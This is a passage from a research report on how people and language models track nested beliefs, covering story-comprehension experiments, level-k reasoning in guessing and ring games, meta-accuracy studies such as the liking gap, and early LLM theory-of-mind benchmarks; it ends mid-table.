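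Readers were fastest on passages with one level of perspective and generally took longer with each added level. Errors on the comprehension questions rose only at the fifth level. Passages with no perspective took about as long as those with four levels. Whalen and colleagues suggest that readers find it harder to organize a text that contains nobody's thoughts, or that these passages contained more information. In a second experiment, 10 new readers had a fixed 23 seconds for each passage and made errors in much the same pattern.

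The extra reading time is only rough evidence about nesting, because the deeper passages also had more complicated grammar. The rise in errors at the fifth level is even weaker evidence of a limit, because Whalen and colleagues found questions at that level difficult to write and considered some of the answers debatable.

The Edinburgh students' accuracy stayed flat from the first level to the seventh, but the higher levels seemed to take more effort. At higher levels, the students were less confident in their answers about mental states and replayed most kinds of question clip more often.

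### Can people follow seven levels or only two?

The high and low scores are compatible if the two kinds of story require different skills. O'Grady and colleagues' stories often state much of the chain outright. In the one about Stephen, Elaine tells Megan that he knows how she and Bernard feel about each other. That sentence supplies most of what a reader needs to answer both the fourth-order and fifth-order questions. In the garden story, no sentence reports what anyone thinks about anyone else's belief about the drawing. The reader has to work out five differing views from who was present at each event.

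People can therefore understand and remember quite long chains of beliefs when a story spells them out, but few can construct a fifth-order chain without help. The Edinburgh results, in which accuracy stayed level across orders, fit this reading. As in the earlier model with one shared premise, accuracy stays level when the same piece of information answers questions at several orders.

Filming does not seem to explain why people found the stories easy. O'Grady and colleagues suggested that people might do better with acted scenes, which are closer to ordinary social life, but their evidence was mixed. People had the most difficulty when an acted story was followed by a narrated question. However, acted questions about mental states were the only kind that people did not replay significantly more often at higher orders, which supports the idea. Jones and colleagues later obtained high scores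 with text alone, as did Wilson and colleagues with the older stories. Acted versions of the revised stories would be a better test, because people would have to track differing beliefs but would not need to picture the scene from a dense paragraph.

Jones and colleagues published their paper a year after Wilson and colleagues published theirs. They support the claim of seven levels but do not discuss Wilson and colleagues' analysis. Their true-or-false format stops people from comparing two options, but people can still get the right answer by following only part of a chain, so the replication does not resolve the main objection.

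Wilson and colleagues can also point out that people rarely put one clause inside another more than once or twice when they speak, and usually reason only one or two steps ahead in strategic games. Effortless reasoning about minds at seven levels would be a remarkable exception to these limits. Wilson and colleagues suggest that test scores may be linked to friendships because people who are more interested in others try harder on these questions.

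The strongest argument that people can still reason deeply about nested beliefs is that the revised stories are unusually hard. With five people, seven places and a chain of beliefs that the reader meets only at the end, they resemble logic puzzles. In a play or novel, the audience may learn what one character believes, then watch a second character find out, and only later see a third misjudge them both. Wilson and colleagues think skilled writers build up chains gradually in this way, as their own step-by-step questions did, so that nobody has to hold the whole chain in mind at once.

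In daily life, people may be able to avoid most of the work of following nested beliefs. When everyone has seen the same event, as in the earlier cake example, following only some of the levels gives the right answer with little effort. This becomes unreliable when people have seen different things or somebody is lying, and a person who stops early may have no sign that the missing levels would have changed the answer.

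## How many steps of nested reasoning show up in strategic games?

In a strategic game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do, so players have to act on their beliefs about one another, usually for money. Even a player who follows a chain of beliefs without error can be wrong about how far the others have followed it. Players also decide for themselves how many steps to reason, whereas a story question fixes the number in advance.

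### Two thirds of the average

In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. People who give no thought to the others might pick anything, so their guesses average about 50. A player who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, or 33.3. One who expects everybody else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and one who expects 22.2 should guess 14.8. With each further step the guess gets closer to 0, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. If everyone chose 0, nobody could gain by changing only their own guess.

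Level-k reasoning turns the argument into a model of behaviour. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-k player best responds to players at level k − 1, which means making the most profitable choice against them. The guesses 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 belong to levels 0 to 3. A level-1 player only needs a view of what others will do, but a level-2 player needs a view of what others expect, so level k requires a belief of order k − 1.

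In the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, which is more plausible than expecting everyone else to reason exactly one step less than they do. Someone who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and so guesses 27.8, rather than the 22.2 they would guess if they thought everyone else was at level 1.

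Rosemarie Nagel ran the best-known version with students in 1995. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the students' average guess as 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The target was two thirds of the average, or about 24, so a level-2 guess would have come close to winning and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

A single guess is weak evidence of how anyone reasoned, however. A player may reach 22 in two careful steps or on a hunch.

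### The ring game

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used a game that ties each level of reasoning to a separate decision. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) reused and described the game in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*. Four players each choose one of three actions. The earnings of players 1, 2 and 3 depend on their own action and the next player's. Player 4's earnings depend on their own action and player 1's, but one action is best for player 4 whatever player 1 does.

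Participants play every position in two versions of the game. The versions differ only in player 4's payoffs, which make a different action best in each. As player 4, a participant only has to read the payoffs. As player 3, the participant also needs a first-order belief that player 4 will take the best action. Player 2 needs a second-order belief about what player 3 expects player 4 to do, and player 1 needs a third-order belief. Someone whose reasoning doesn't reach player 4 has no reason to change actions between versions, because their own payoffs are the same in both.

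Kneeland estimated that 93% of participants were rational, meaning they chose what paid best given their own beliefs. An estimated 71% were rational and also believed that others were, 44% held second-order beliefs of this kind, and 22% held beliefs of at least the third order. Dividing each share by the one before gives 0.76, 0.62 and 0.50. These ratios don't fit the constant-ratio model, in which every step is equally likely to succeed. Even with a ratio chosen to match the first and last shares, the model predicts 58% and 36% in between, well below Kneeland's 71% and 44%. The falling ratios look more like the effect of rising noise or accumulating bias.

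Kübler and Weizsäcker measured more directly how noise rises with the level of reasoning, using a game about copying. Players choose in turn, and each can first pay a small fee for private information. In equilibrium, only the first player pays. The others can infer the information from that player's choice, so they do best to copy the choice and save the fee. In the experiment, people bought far more information than they would in equilibrium. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated the noise with a model that has a separate error rate for each level, and also found that people used only short chains of reasoning.

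Buying the information isn't necessarily a mistake, though. It is sensible for somebody who doubts that the first player used theirs properly.

### Unable to go further, or expecting others to stop?

Most experiments of this kind leave the same doubt about whether a player's choice reflects a limit on reasoning or a belief about other people. A player who guesses 22 may be unable to take a third step, or may be able to take ten but expect everyone else to stop at 33. In Nagel's experiment, that expectation was roughly correct.

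Chen and colleagues tried to control what players believed about their opponents. They analyzed the choices of 293 students at National Taiwan University, who played the ring game and a two-person guessing game in which players earned more the closer their number was to a fixed fraction of the other player's number. In one condition, the students played against computers. The instructions said that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, expected everybody else to do the same, and believed that everybody knew what the computers were trying to do. In the other condition, the students faced choices that other participants had made earlier.

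The table adds up Chen and colleagues' classifications to give the share of students who reached at least each level.

| Game and opponents | Rational | First-order belief | Second-order | Third-order | Ratios between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeland, ring game, people | 93% | 71% | 44% | 22% | 0.76, 0.62, 0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, ring game, people's past choices | 98% | 48% | 21% | 15% | 0.49, 0.44, 0.69 |
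| Chen and colleagues, ring game, computers | 99% | 59% | 34% | 25% | 0.59, 0.58, 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues, guessing game, people's past choices | 87% | 39% | 20% | 16% | 0.45, 0.52, 0.80 |
| Chen and colleagues, guessing game, computers | 85% | 47% | 36% | 30% | 0.55, 0.77, 0.83 |

When people played against fully rational computers, the share who reached the third order rose from 15% to 25% in the ring game and from 16% to 30% in the guessing game. So some people had stopped earlier because of what they expected of others. But at least 70% still fell short, even though they had no reason to expect the computers to stop early. Limited ability is the obvious explanation, but caution may also have played a part. In one version of the ring game, the equilibrium action could earn players 1 to 3 nothing if others made a mistake, and a fair number of students chose the action whose worst possible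 payoff was highest.

In all four rows of Chen and colleagues' data, the last step has the highest ratio, so people who reached a second-order belief usually went on to a third. This is probably because the steps are all alike, and someone who has seen the pattern can repeat it. The averages would then combine people who see the pattern with people who don't. The steady worsening in Kneeland's data is therefore not a general rule about nested reasoning, and part of it may come from how she assigned people to levels. Her method assumes that shallow reasoners ignore changes in payoffs far from their own, but Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three-quarters of participants changed their actions between two identical ring games. Chen and colleagues instead gave each person the highest level that their choices matched, which will sometimes credit a lucky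 guess.

Students' depth of reasoning was not very stable either. Against computers, 38% of students reached the same level in both games, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Against people's past choices, the figures were 41% and 40%. Rankings were more stable. If one student outranked another in the first game, the order was over three times as likely to stay the same as to reverse. The later journal version, *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control*, adds that people at intermediate levels were inconsistent across games. Short-term memory did not predict a student's level, but a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did.

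Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, reanalyzed Kneeland's data to look for people who could reason further than their choices suggested. In one of their examples, a player can take a sure 16 or choose an option that pays 18 if the other player is rational and 2 if he follows a superstition about lucky numbers. The sure 16 is better if the chance of superstition exceeds one in eight. A player who takes it has thought about the other's reasoning and decided not to rely on it. When the other's payoffs change between two versions of a game, such a player may still change actions, but not always to the one that someone certain of the other's rationality would choose. A player with no theory of how the other behaves has no reason to change.

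By this test, 38% of participants could reason to at least the third order, but just over half of them acted as if they stopped earlier. Among people whose choices suggested they stopped at or before a first-order belief, 47% could go further. Friedenberg and colleagues simulated random mistakes to see whether they could explain this pattern, and the simulations did not reproduce it. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) propose another reason for stopping. A player may accept that the others are rational and still feel unable to predict them, for instance because they may reason more deeply than the player can.

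In these experiments, most people act on first- or second-order beliefs at most, and about a quarter go further. Some of those who stop early do so on purpose.

### Language models in the guessing game

Alekseenko and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on 16 versions of the guessing game that researchers had earlier run with people. The prompt described the opponents, and each model answered 50 times per version. The table gives the average guesses in the two 18-player versions taken from Nagel, and the guess that would have been the best reply to her students.

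| Player | Two thirds of the average | Half of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| Best reply to those students | about 24 | about 13 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Every model guessed lower than the students did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models see their opponents as more sophisticated than people do. This is a fair comparison with people, but it doesn't mean that the models were wrong, because the students guessed too high. In the first version, the two GPT models came close to the best reply, while Llama guessed as though the students would average about 4. In the second, Claude was nearly right and the GPT models guessed too high, crediting the students with too little reasoning. Only Gemini and Llama clearly overestimated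 the students' reasoning in both versions.

The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A low guess might therefore reflect the model's belief about students or its failure to play the part of one. The models did change their guesses depending on their opponents. Gemini guessed an average of 0.4 against people with high scores on a reasoning test and 24.9 against people with low scores.

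The five models did worse in a two-player version of the game, where players don't need beliefs about their opponent because the lower number always wins and 0 can never lose. Against first-year economics students, their average choices ranged from 19 to 26. People miss this too, as only 10% of students in the original experiment chose 0.

Some tests do not find that models reason further than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the models reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below the usual human results. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested one older family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models mostly guessed lower numbers, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps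 of reasoning but wrongly started from 100. Each model's guesses clustered at one or two values, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels.

Teo also had the models play a ten-round game in which four players each choose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. In the human data, people began by giving about half their tokens, then gave about 0.9 fewer each round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. It could respond to a belief it was given, but it did not seem to revise its beliefs between rounds. Teo calls such models static level-k players. The label may not fit stronger models, since Teo cites tests in which frontier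 models stopped cooperating in the last round.

### Ten levels, told or inferred

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out two faults in the games usually used to measure levels of reasoning. Models' training data probably included descriptions of these games, and different levels can lead to the same action. In a simple bargaining game, for example, a level-2 player may make the same demand as a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which each level they scored leads to a different action.

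In one game, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player earns a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 below the other, or 8 for choosing 1 below. A level-0 player chooses 70, a level-1 player chooses 68, and each further level subtracts 2. The best reply to a level-5 player, who chooses 60, is 58. A model could reach 58 by continuing the pattern, without reasoning about the other player. Another game, with five players in a ring, is designed to guard against this. Its successive answers are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model that subtracts 3 every time gets 8 instead of 18 at the fourth step.

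Four models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the deepest correct reply was at level 10 and needed a ninth-order belief. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro were right 83% to 93% of the time in the two-player games and 71% to 87% of the time in the ring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 41% to 54% of the time, but in every game at least 91% of its answers were within one level of the correct one.

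Sonnet's written reasoning shows that it got each step right but took one too few, rather than making independent errors at each step. It began to fall short when the correct reply was deeper than level 4, which is also where the prompts changed. Zhang and Sarkar described the shallower opponents in ordinary language but named the level of the deeper ones. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth.

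In a second condition, the prompt left out the description, but a model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. With the least variation, accuracy was still 81% to 91% in the game with numbers from 50 to 70, but it was 55% to 66% in the ring, 10% to 18% in an auction where both players pay their bids, and under 3% in a game about dividing a prize. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth than at using a stated one.

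The scoring may explain much of that fall. It counts only the reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct, but a good player considers all the opponent's possible moves and how likely each one is. In the auction, a level-4 opponent bids 4 about 63% of the time and 5 about 23% of the time. The "correct" bid of 5 earns 4.0 on average, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9. In the game about dividing a prize, the "correct" demand of 18 against a level-1 opponent earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5. Models that handled the uncertainty well would lose marks in these two games, which had the lowest scores. Most auction answers were within one level of the target, which is consistent with this explanation.

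Past moves also make nested reasoning less necessary. A model shown an opponent repeatedly choosing 60 can answer 58 without reasoning about the opponent's motives. This may explain why Sonnet scored 81% in that game when given past moves but 49% when given a description. Models were more accurate when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with such a remark and 19% without, but only 6% of its trials included one, and those trials may have been easier.

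### Do models credit people with too much rationality?

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with gambles instead of games. Models predicted which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. In the simplest sense, a rational person chooses the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. This rule had a correlation of 0.48 with people's actual choices, but 0.94 with GPT-4o's predictions when the model reasoned step by step.

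Step-by-step reasoning still raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, so the extra rationality came partly from correcting careless answers. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

People similarly tend to interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer somebody's preferences from a choice, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. A model trained on human writing may have learned to overestimate rationality from it, and would then sound sensible to human readers even when its predictions were inaccurate.

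This is good evidence of over-attribution in models from 2024 choosing between gambles, which doesn't require thinking about anyone else. The evidence from games is weaker, because most studies record how models play, not what they predict. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects comparisons from several kinds of game and finds that models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. A model could play that way whether its view of people is accurate or mistaken. The results from guessing games, where the best reply is known, went in both directions.

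In Dana's case, a model that overrates her reasoning may wrongly assume that she will notice what its note leaves out.

### What people expect of models

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person guessing game for £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students choosing 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

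The students always played against the models after playing against people, so some of the change may come from practice. Excluding the one session that began with the human version reduced the difference in average guesses to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

The students who chose 0 were wrong about the models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50, a level-0 answer. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The ideal guess against those opponents was about 29, which was also the students' average guess against people.

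In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. More than 200 people took part in the first tournament, and language models joined later ones. People barely changed their strategies when the models joined, and still did better than the models. Deeper reasoning helped only players who reached the depth the game required. Those who reasoned less or more deeply than that had no clear advantage over players with very simple strategies.

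## How well do people know what others think of them?

People have a fair idea of their general reputation but know much less about what a particular person thinks of them. Ana needs only a first-order belief to judge how friendly Ben finds her, so she is unlikely to lose track of who believes what. She is more likely to go wrong because she lacks feedback, since Ben may be too polite to say what he thinks, or because she relies on how she sees herself.

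### Measuring meta-accuracy

Psychologists usually ask one person to guess how another sees them. Ana might guess how strongly Ben would agree, on a scale of 1 to 7, that she is friendly, and Ben then gives his actual rating. The psychologists correlate guesses with ratings across many people. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. *ARRMA* (Malloy, 2022) reports a median correlation of 0.58 for judgements of personality traits and an average of 0.47 across five studies of liking, both from the psychologist David Kenny's work.

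The 0.58 is for how well people know what others in general think of them. Suppose Ben, Carol and Dan rate Ana's friendliness at 6, 5 and 4, and she guesses 5 for each of them. Her average guess is right, but she can't tell who finds her friendliest. To test whether people can tell, researchers have everyone in a group rate everyone else and then subtract each person's usual rating. If Ben gives everybody a 6, his 6 for Ana doesn't show that he finds her friendlier than anyone else. Malloy reports that relatives, friends and co-workers, some of whom had known each other for decades, were better at judging how attractive they were to the group as a whole than to a particular member.

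Ana can also be right without any insight into Ben. People tend to assume that others feel about them as they feel about others, and when liking is mutual, this gives the right answer. Malloy's model separates this effect from insight with the formula c = (m − r·a)/(1 − r²). Here m is the correlation between guesses and actual liking, r is how far liking is mutual, and a is how closely people's guesses follow their own liking. c is how closely guesses follow the other person's liking when the guesser's own liking is held constant. If m is 0.47 and, for illustration, r is 0.4 and a is 0.8, then c is only 0.18. In the groups Malloy describes, people assumed much more mutual attraction than there was.

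A correlation also misses any error that everyone shares. If every guess were one point too low, the correlation would still be 1. Many researchers therefore also subtract the actual rating from the guess. *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* (Tsankova and Tair, 2021) reviewed 20 articles. Ten relied mainly on simple correlations, differences or similar measures, seven separated general reputation from particular relationships, and three did both.

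### One observer or fifteen

How accurate people's guesses appear depends heavily on how many observers' ratings are averaged. Wu and Zheng (2019), in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, collected the latest 20 social media posts from each of 123 young adults at a Chinese university. Nearly all of them then guessed how readers of the posts would judge their personality, and 14 to 16 strangers read each person's posts and rated that person's personality. Depending on the trait, guesses correlated at 0.06 to 0.17 with single strangers' ratings, but at 0.10 to 0.30 with the average of the strangers' ratings.

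A stranger's rating reflects both an impression that other raters share and personal quirks that nobody could have guessed. Averaging the ratings partly cancels the quirks, so people's guesses about how they are seen correlate more strongly with the average than with a single rating. If guesses correlate at r with one rater's judgements, and any two raters' judgements correlate at s, then guesses correlate with the average of n raters at r × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)s)). With r at 0.16 and s at 0.25, that correlation is 0.29 for 15 raters and would be 0.32 for an unlimited number.

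Averaging changes the question from what one reader thinks to what readers think on the whole, without making the person guessing any better informed. Someone who has to please a single reader faces the harder question. Averaging can't explain the whole gap between these results and Kenny's 0.58, because even the averaged figures reach only 0.30. Strangers reading edited screenshots are also a much less familiar audience than people in a dormitory or an office.

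The lowest figure was for openness to new ideas and experiences, where people's guesses correlated at only 0.10 with readers' average judgement. Wishful thinking may have contributed, because the same guesses correlated at 0.74 with how people wanted to come across.

### Self-view, behaviour and feedback

de Vries, Broks and colleagues (2022), in *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, describe three steps, proposed by Erika Carlson and Kenny, by which people work out how others see them. They think about what they are like, then about how they have been behaving, and then about how others have responded.

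Norhan Elsaadawy and Carlson, summarizing six of their studies for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, write that people often assume others see them as they see themselves. This leads to errors when the two views differ. Friends and relatives in particular tend to think better of people than those people think of themselves, so this assumption makes their guesses too low. But de Vries and colleagues cite evidence that people also have some insight into their reputation beyond their self-view.

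People's feelings are also more vivid to themselves than to anyone watching. In *Perception of arousal in social anxiety*, volunteers received false feedback about their bodily arousal during a conversation. Those whose feedback showed an increase overestimated how visible their anxiety was by more than those who received no such signal, so a false belief about their own bodies made them more wrong about what others could see.

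Feedback can be missing, misleading or overlooked. *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby et al., 2018) points out that people hide their opinions out of politeness and hold back signs of interest for fear of rejection. Some signs remain, because when two assistants watched videos of 15 conversations between strangers, their ratings predicted how much the speakers liked each other. But the ratings didn't reliably predict how much the speakers thought their partners liked them. Boothby et al. conclude that people overlook the signs, although with only 30 speakers, the study can't rule out that the speakers used them to some extent. A reviewer like Dana, who approves a note without comment, gives far fewer signs.

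### The spotlight effect

People overestimate how much others notice about them. In *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000) asked 15 students to put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students would have been embarrassed to wear. Each wearer walked into a room where other students were filling in questionnaires, and left a moment later. On average, wearers guessed that 46% of the people in the room could name the face on the shirt, but only 23% could. In a second experiment, 15 students chose a shirt they were happy to wear, showing Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King Jr. They guessed 48% on average, but the true figure was 8%.

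The wearers' guesses hardly differed between the two experiments, although far fewer observers noticed the second set of shirts. Gilovich and colleagues suspect that those observers had a more absorbing questionnaire. If so, the wearers' larger error came partly from not knowing how absorbed the observers were. Wearing the shirt also mattered, because people who watched a video re-enactment of the first experiment gave lower estimates than the wearers did.

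Gilovich and colleagues argue that people start from how much they themselves are thinking about the shirt and then adjust too little. They asked 44 wearers of another embarrassing shirt whether they had considered any other numbers before answering. Of the 30 who recalled considering only higher numbers or only lower ones, 23 had considered higher ones. The effect's existence is better established than its size. The first experiment had 15 wearers, and its results are compatible with an average overestimate of 9 to 38 percentage points.

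The effect also appeared in conversation. After 193 students had discussed the problems of American inner cities in small groups, they overestimated how highly the others would rank them for advancing the discussion, making speech errors and making offensive remarks. Their guesses still correlated with the others' rankings, at 0.34 to 0.79. On average, they expected the others to credit them with 23% of the talking, and the others credited them with 21%. The true average must have been about 22%, given the sizes of the groups, so the others were slightly wrong too, but meta-accuracy is measured against what others think even when they are wrong.

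### The liking gap

After a conversation, people tend to underestimate how much the other person liked them. Boothby et al. had pairs of strangers talk for five minutes and analyzed answers from 34 people. On a 7-point scale, participants rated how much they liked their partners at 5.82 on average and guessed that their partners liked them at 5.17. Everyone gave and received a rating, so the average liking given must equal the average received, and the difference of 0.65 is an error in the guesses.

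Among 102 people who could talk for as long as they liked, up to 45 minutes, the gap averaged 0.38 and was about the same after short and long conversations. At a series of workshops on talking to strangers, the gap grew. Before they met, people expected to find their partners more interesting than their partners would find them, by 0.4 points on a 5-point scale. After five minutes of talking, the difference was 0.7, because they had raised their opinion of their partners by more than they raised their guesses of what their partners thought of them.

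| Study | What people guessed | Average guess | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilovich and colleagues, embarrassing shirt | Observers who could name the face | 46% | 23% |
| Gilovich and colleagues, chosen shirt | Observers who could name the face | 48% | 8% |
| Gilovich and colleagues, group discussion | Share of the talking, in others' eyes | 23% | 21% |
| Boothby et al., five-minute conversation | Partner's liking, out of 7 | 5.17 | 5.82 |
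| Boothby et al., workshop conversation | Partner's interest, out of 5 | 3.61 | 4.30 |

Boothby et al. also followed first-year students who shared dormitory suites. The gap lasted from September to February but had gone by May, perhaps because the students knew each other well by then or had just discussed whom to live with next. A $100 prize for accurate guesses made no difference, but the researchers offered it only in May, after the gap had gone, so this result is weak evidence about whether effort can close it.

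Self-criticism seems to be part of the cause. In another of their experiments, people thought the moments that shaped their partner's impression of them were more negative than the moments that shaped their own impression of the partner. This difference statistically accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

Later work has found the same gap. *Insecurity leads us to underestimate how much others like us* (Young, 2025) reports a study by Hasagani Tissera and colleagues of about 2,700 people who chatted with strangers or fellow students. The vast majority underestimated how much their partners liked them. Tissera and colleagues distinguish this actual gap from a perceived gap, the difference between how much someone likes a partner and how much they think the partner likes them. Less secure people had larger perceived gaps, but their guesses about how much their partners liked them were no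 less accurate.

This helps to explain a result from the first experiment. Boothby et al. found a gap of 1.14 points among the shyest third of people and 0.25 among the least shy. This was the perceived gap, between how much people liked their partners and how much they guessed their partners liked them. About two-thirds of the difference between the two groups arose because the shy people liked their partners more, and a third because they guessed lower. With ten people in each group, that split is rough.

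The mistake may not have affected the conversations much, since Tissera and colleagues found no link between either gap and how much people enjoyed them. It could matter more at a job interview or on a date. People who expect others to view them negatively are more likely to start out hostile, according to research that de Vries and colleagues cite.

### Do the errors lean one way?

On most traits, people in Elsaadawy and Carlson's studies underestimated how well others thought of them. Only about 48% guessed too low, though, while 34% were accurate and 18% guessed too high. Extraversion was the main exception. After first meeting someone one-on-one, people overestimated how outgoing they had seemed, but they underestimated it after meeting in a small group.

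Tsankova and Tair (2022), in *Meta-Accuracy on the Internet*, had 189 people upload a selfie and a few sentences about themselves, which 18 to 21 strangers rated. People overestimated how warm they looked in their selfies and underestimated how competent they sounded in their texts. Their guesses correlated with the strangers' average ratings at 0.46 to 0.49 for warmth and 0.23 for competence.

People make a similar mistake about what other groups think of them. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara (2020) asked people, including American Democrats and Republicans, how the other side would react to their own side's actions. Participants expected more hostility than the other side reported. The bias appeared when the groups were competing but not when they were cooperating. It also appeared when people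 guessed how members of their own group would react, so prejudice against opponents can't be the only cause. In *The general fault in our fault lines*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found broadly the same pattern. In both studies, telling people how the other side really felt reduced their negative beliefs about its motives.

The errors include a good deal of bias as well as noise, and the bias depends on what people are judging. People tend to overestimate how much others notice about them and underestimate how much others like them. Someone who stumbles can easily make both mistakes by thinking that everyone saw it and thought less of them.

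### What they think I think of them

To judge whether Ben knows that she likes him, Ana needs a second-order belief, a belief about what he believes about her attitude. People tend to overestimate how well others can read their minds. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) named this bias and showed that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. As with the spotlight effect, the proposed explanation is that people start from their own vivid experience and adjust too little.

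Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found the illusion of transparency among negotiators. Those who were trying to hide their preferences thought they had revealed more than they had, and experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences also thought they had conveyed more than they had. A further experiment ruled out the simplest explanation, that people assume others know whatever they know themselves.

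That assumption does cause errors in other settings. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes experiments by Boaz Keysar in which people read about a conversation that ended with an ambiguous remark. Readers who had information suggesting the speaker was being sarcastic were more likely to think the listener would hear the sarcasm, even though the listener didn't have that information.

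A related finding did not replicate. In an earlier experiment, people who had received information about a partner estimated a 41% chance that the partner would catch them in a lie, compared with 33% for people who had not. When Transparent Replications repeated the experiment with 475 people, both groups estimated 33%. The experiment tested what makes people feel transparent, so the failed replication isn't evidence against the illusion of transparency itself.

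Second-order guesses can therefore be biased too, but none of these experiments shows whether they are worse than first-order ones. Testing that would require asking the same people both questions on the same scale, and there is little direct evidence. The liking gap shows why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose Ana and Ben each like the other at 5.8 and each guess that the other likes them at 5.2. If Ana thinks her liking is plain to see, she will expect Ben to guess 5.8, so her second-order error will be as large as her first-order one but in the opposite direction. If she realizes that Ben has doubts like her own, she may get the second question right while still getting the first one wrong. The experiments by Madarász and colleagues on what people expect others to know suggest something in between, where people allow for others' biases but not by enough.

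## How accurate are language models at each level of nesting?

Leading models answer most first-order questions about a story correctly. Their accuracy on deeper questions depends heavily on the test and on whether they reason before answering. In a demanding test from October 2026, four leading models averaged 20.0% on fourth-order questions when they answered immediately and 60.5% when they reasoned first. Scores on earlier tests ranged from near zero to better than those of adults, and one model's scores covered that whole range.

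### Two early results for GPT-4

Researchers still use or cite two tests from 2023 and 2024, although the models in those studies are long out of date. The older test, *Hi-ToM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), uses script-generated stories about five people and an object. In one story, the five enter a workshop where a pear is in a red chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves, and Charlotte and Benjamin leave after her without touching it. Aiden then moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella puts it back in the chest. Half the stories also contain misleading claims, as when Aiden announces afterwards that the pear is in a blue drawer. Under the rules printed with each story, characters tend to believe anyone who left the room later than they did.

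Each story comes with five multiple-choice questions, one at each order from zero to four, with up to 15 options. GPT-4, the best of the four models, answered 59% of all questions correctly and more than 20% of fourth-order questions. He and colleagues also reported joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. Joint accuracy fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at fourth order, but it can never rise with order because of how it is defined. A model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, independently, would have a joint accuracy of 33% at fourth order, even though its accuracy on individual questions was the same at every order.

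GPT-4 also tended to repeat its first-order answers. They matched 60% of its fourth-order answers, but only 22% of the correct fourth-order answers.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, by Street and colleagues, reported a very different result for GPT-4. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* in January 2026. The researchers used seven new handwritten stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as workplace competition and infidelity, and 140 true-or-false statements about them. Half the statements were about facts, to check comprehension. The other half were about what characters thought, wanted or felt, with 14 at each of five levels. The researchers collected 29,259 human responses in the UK, with each person judging one statement. The table numbers the levels as this report does, one lower than in the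 paper.

| Nominal order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (a Google model) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 100% | 96% |
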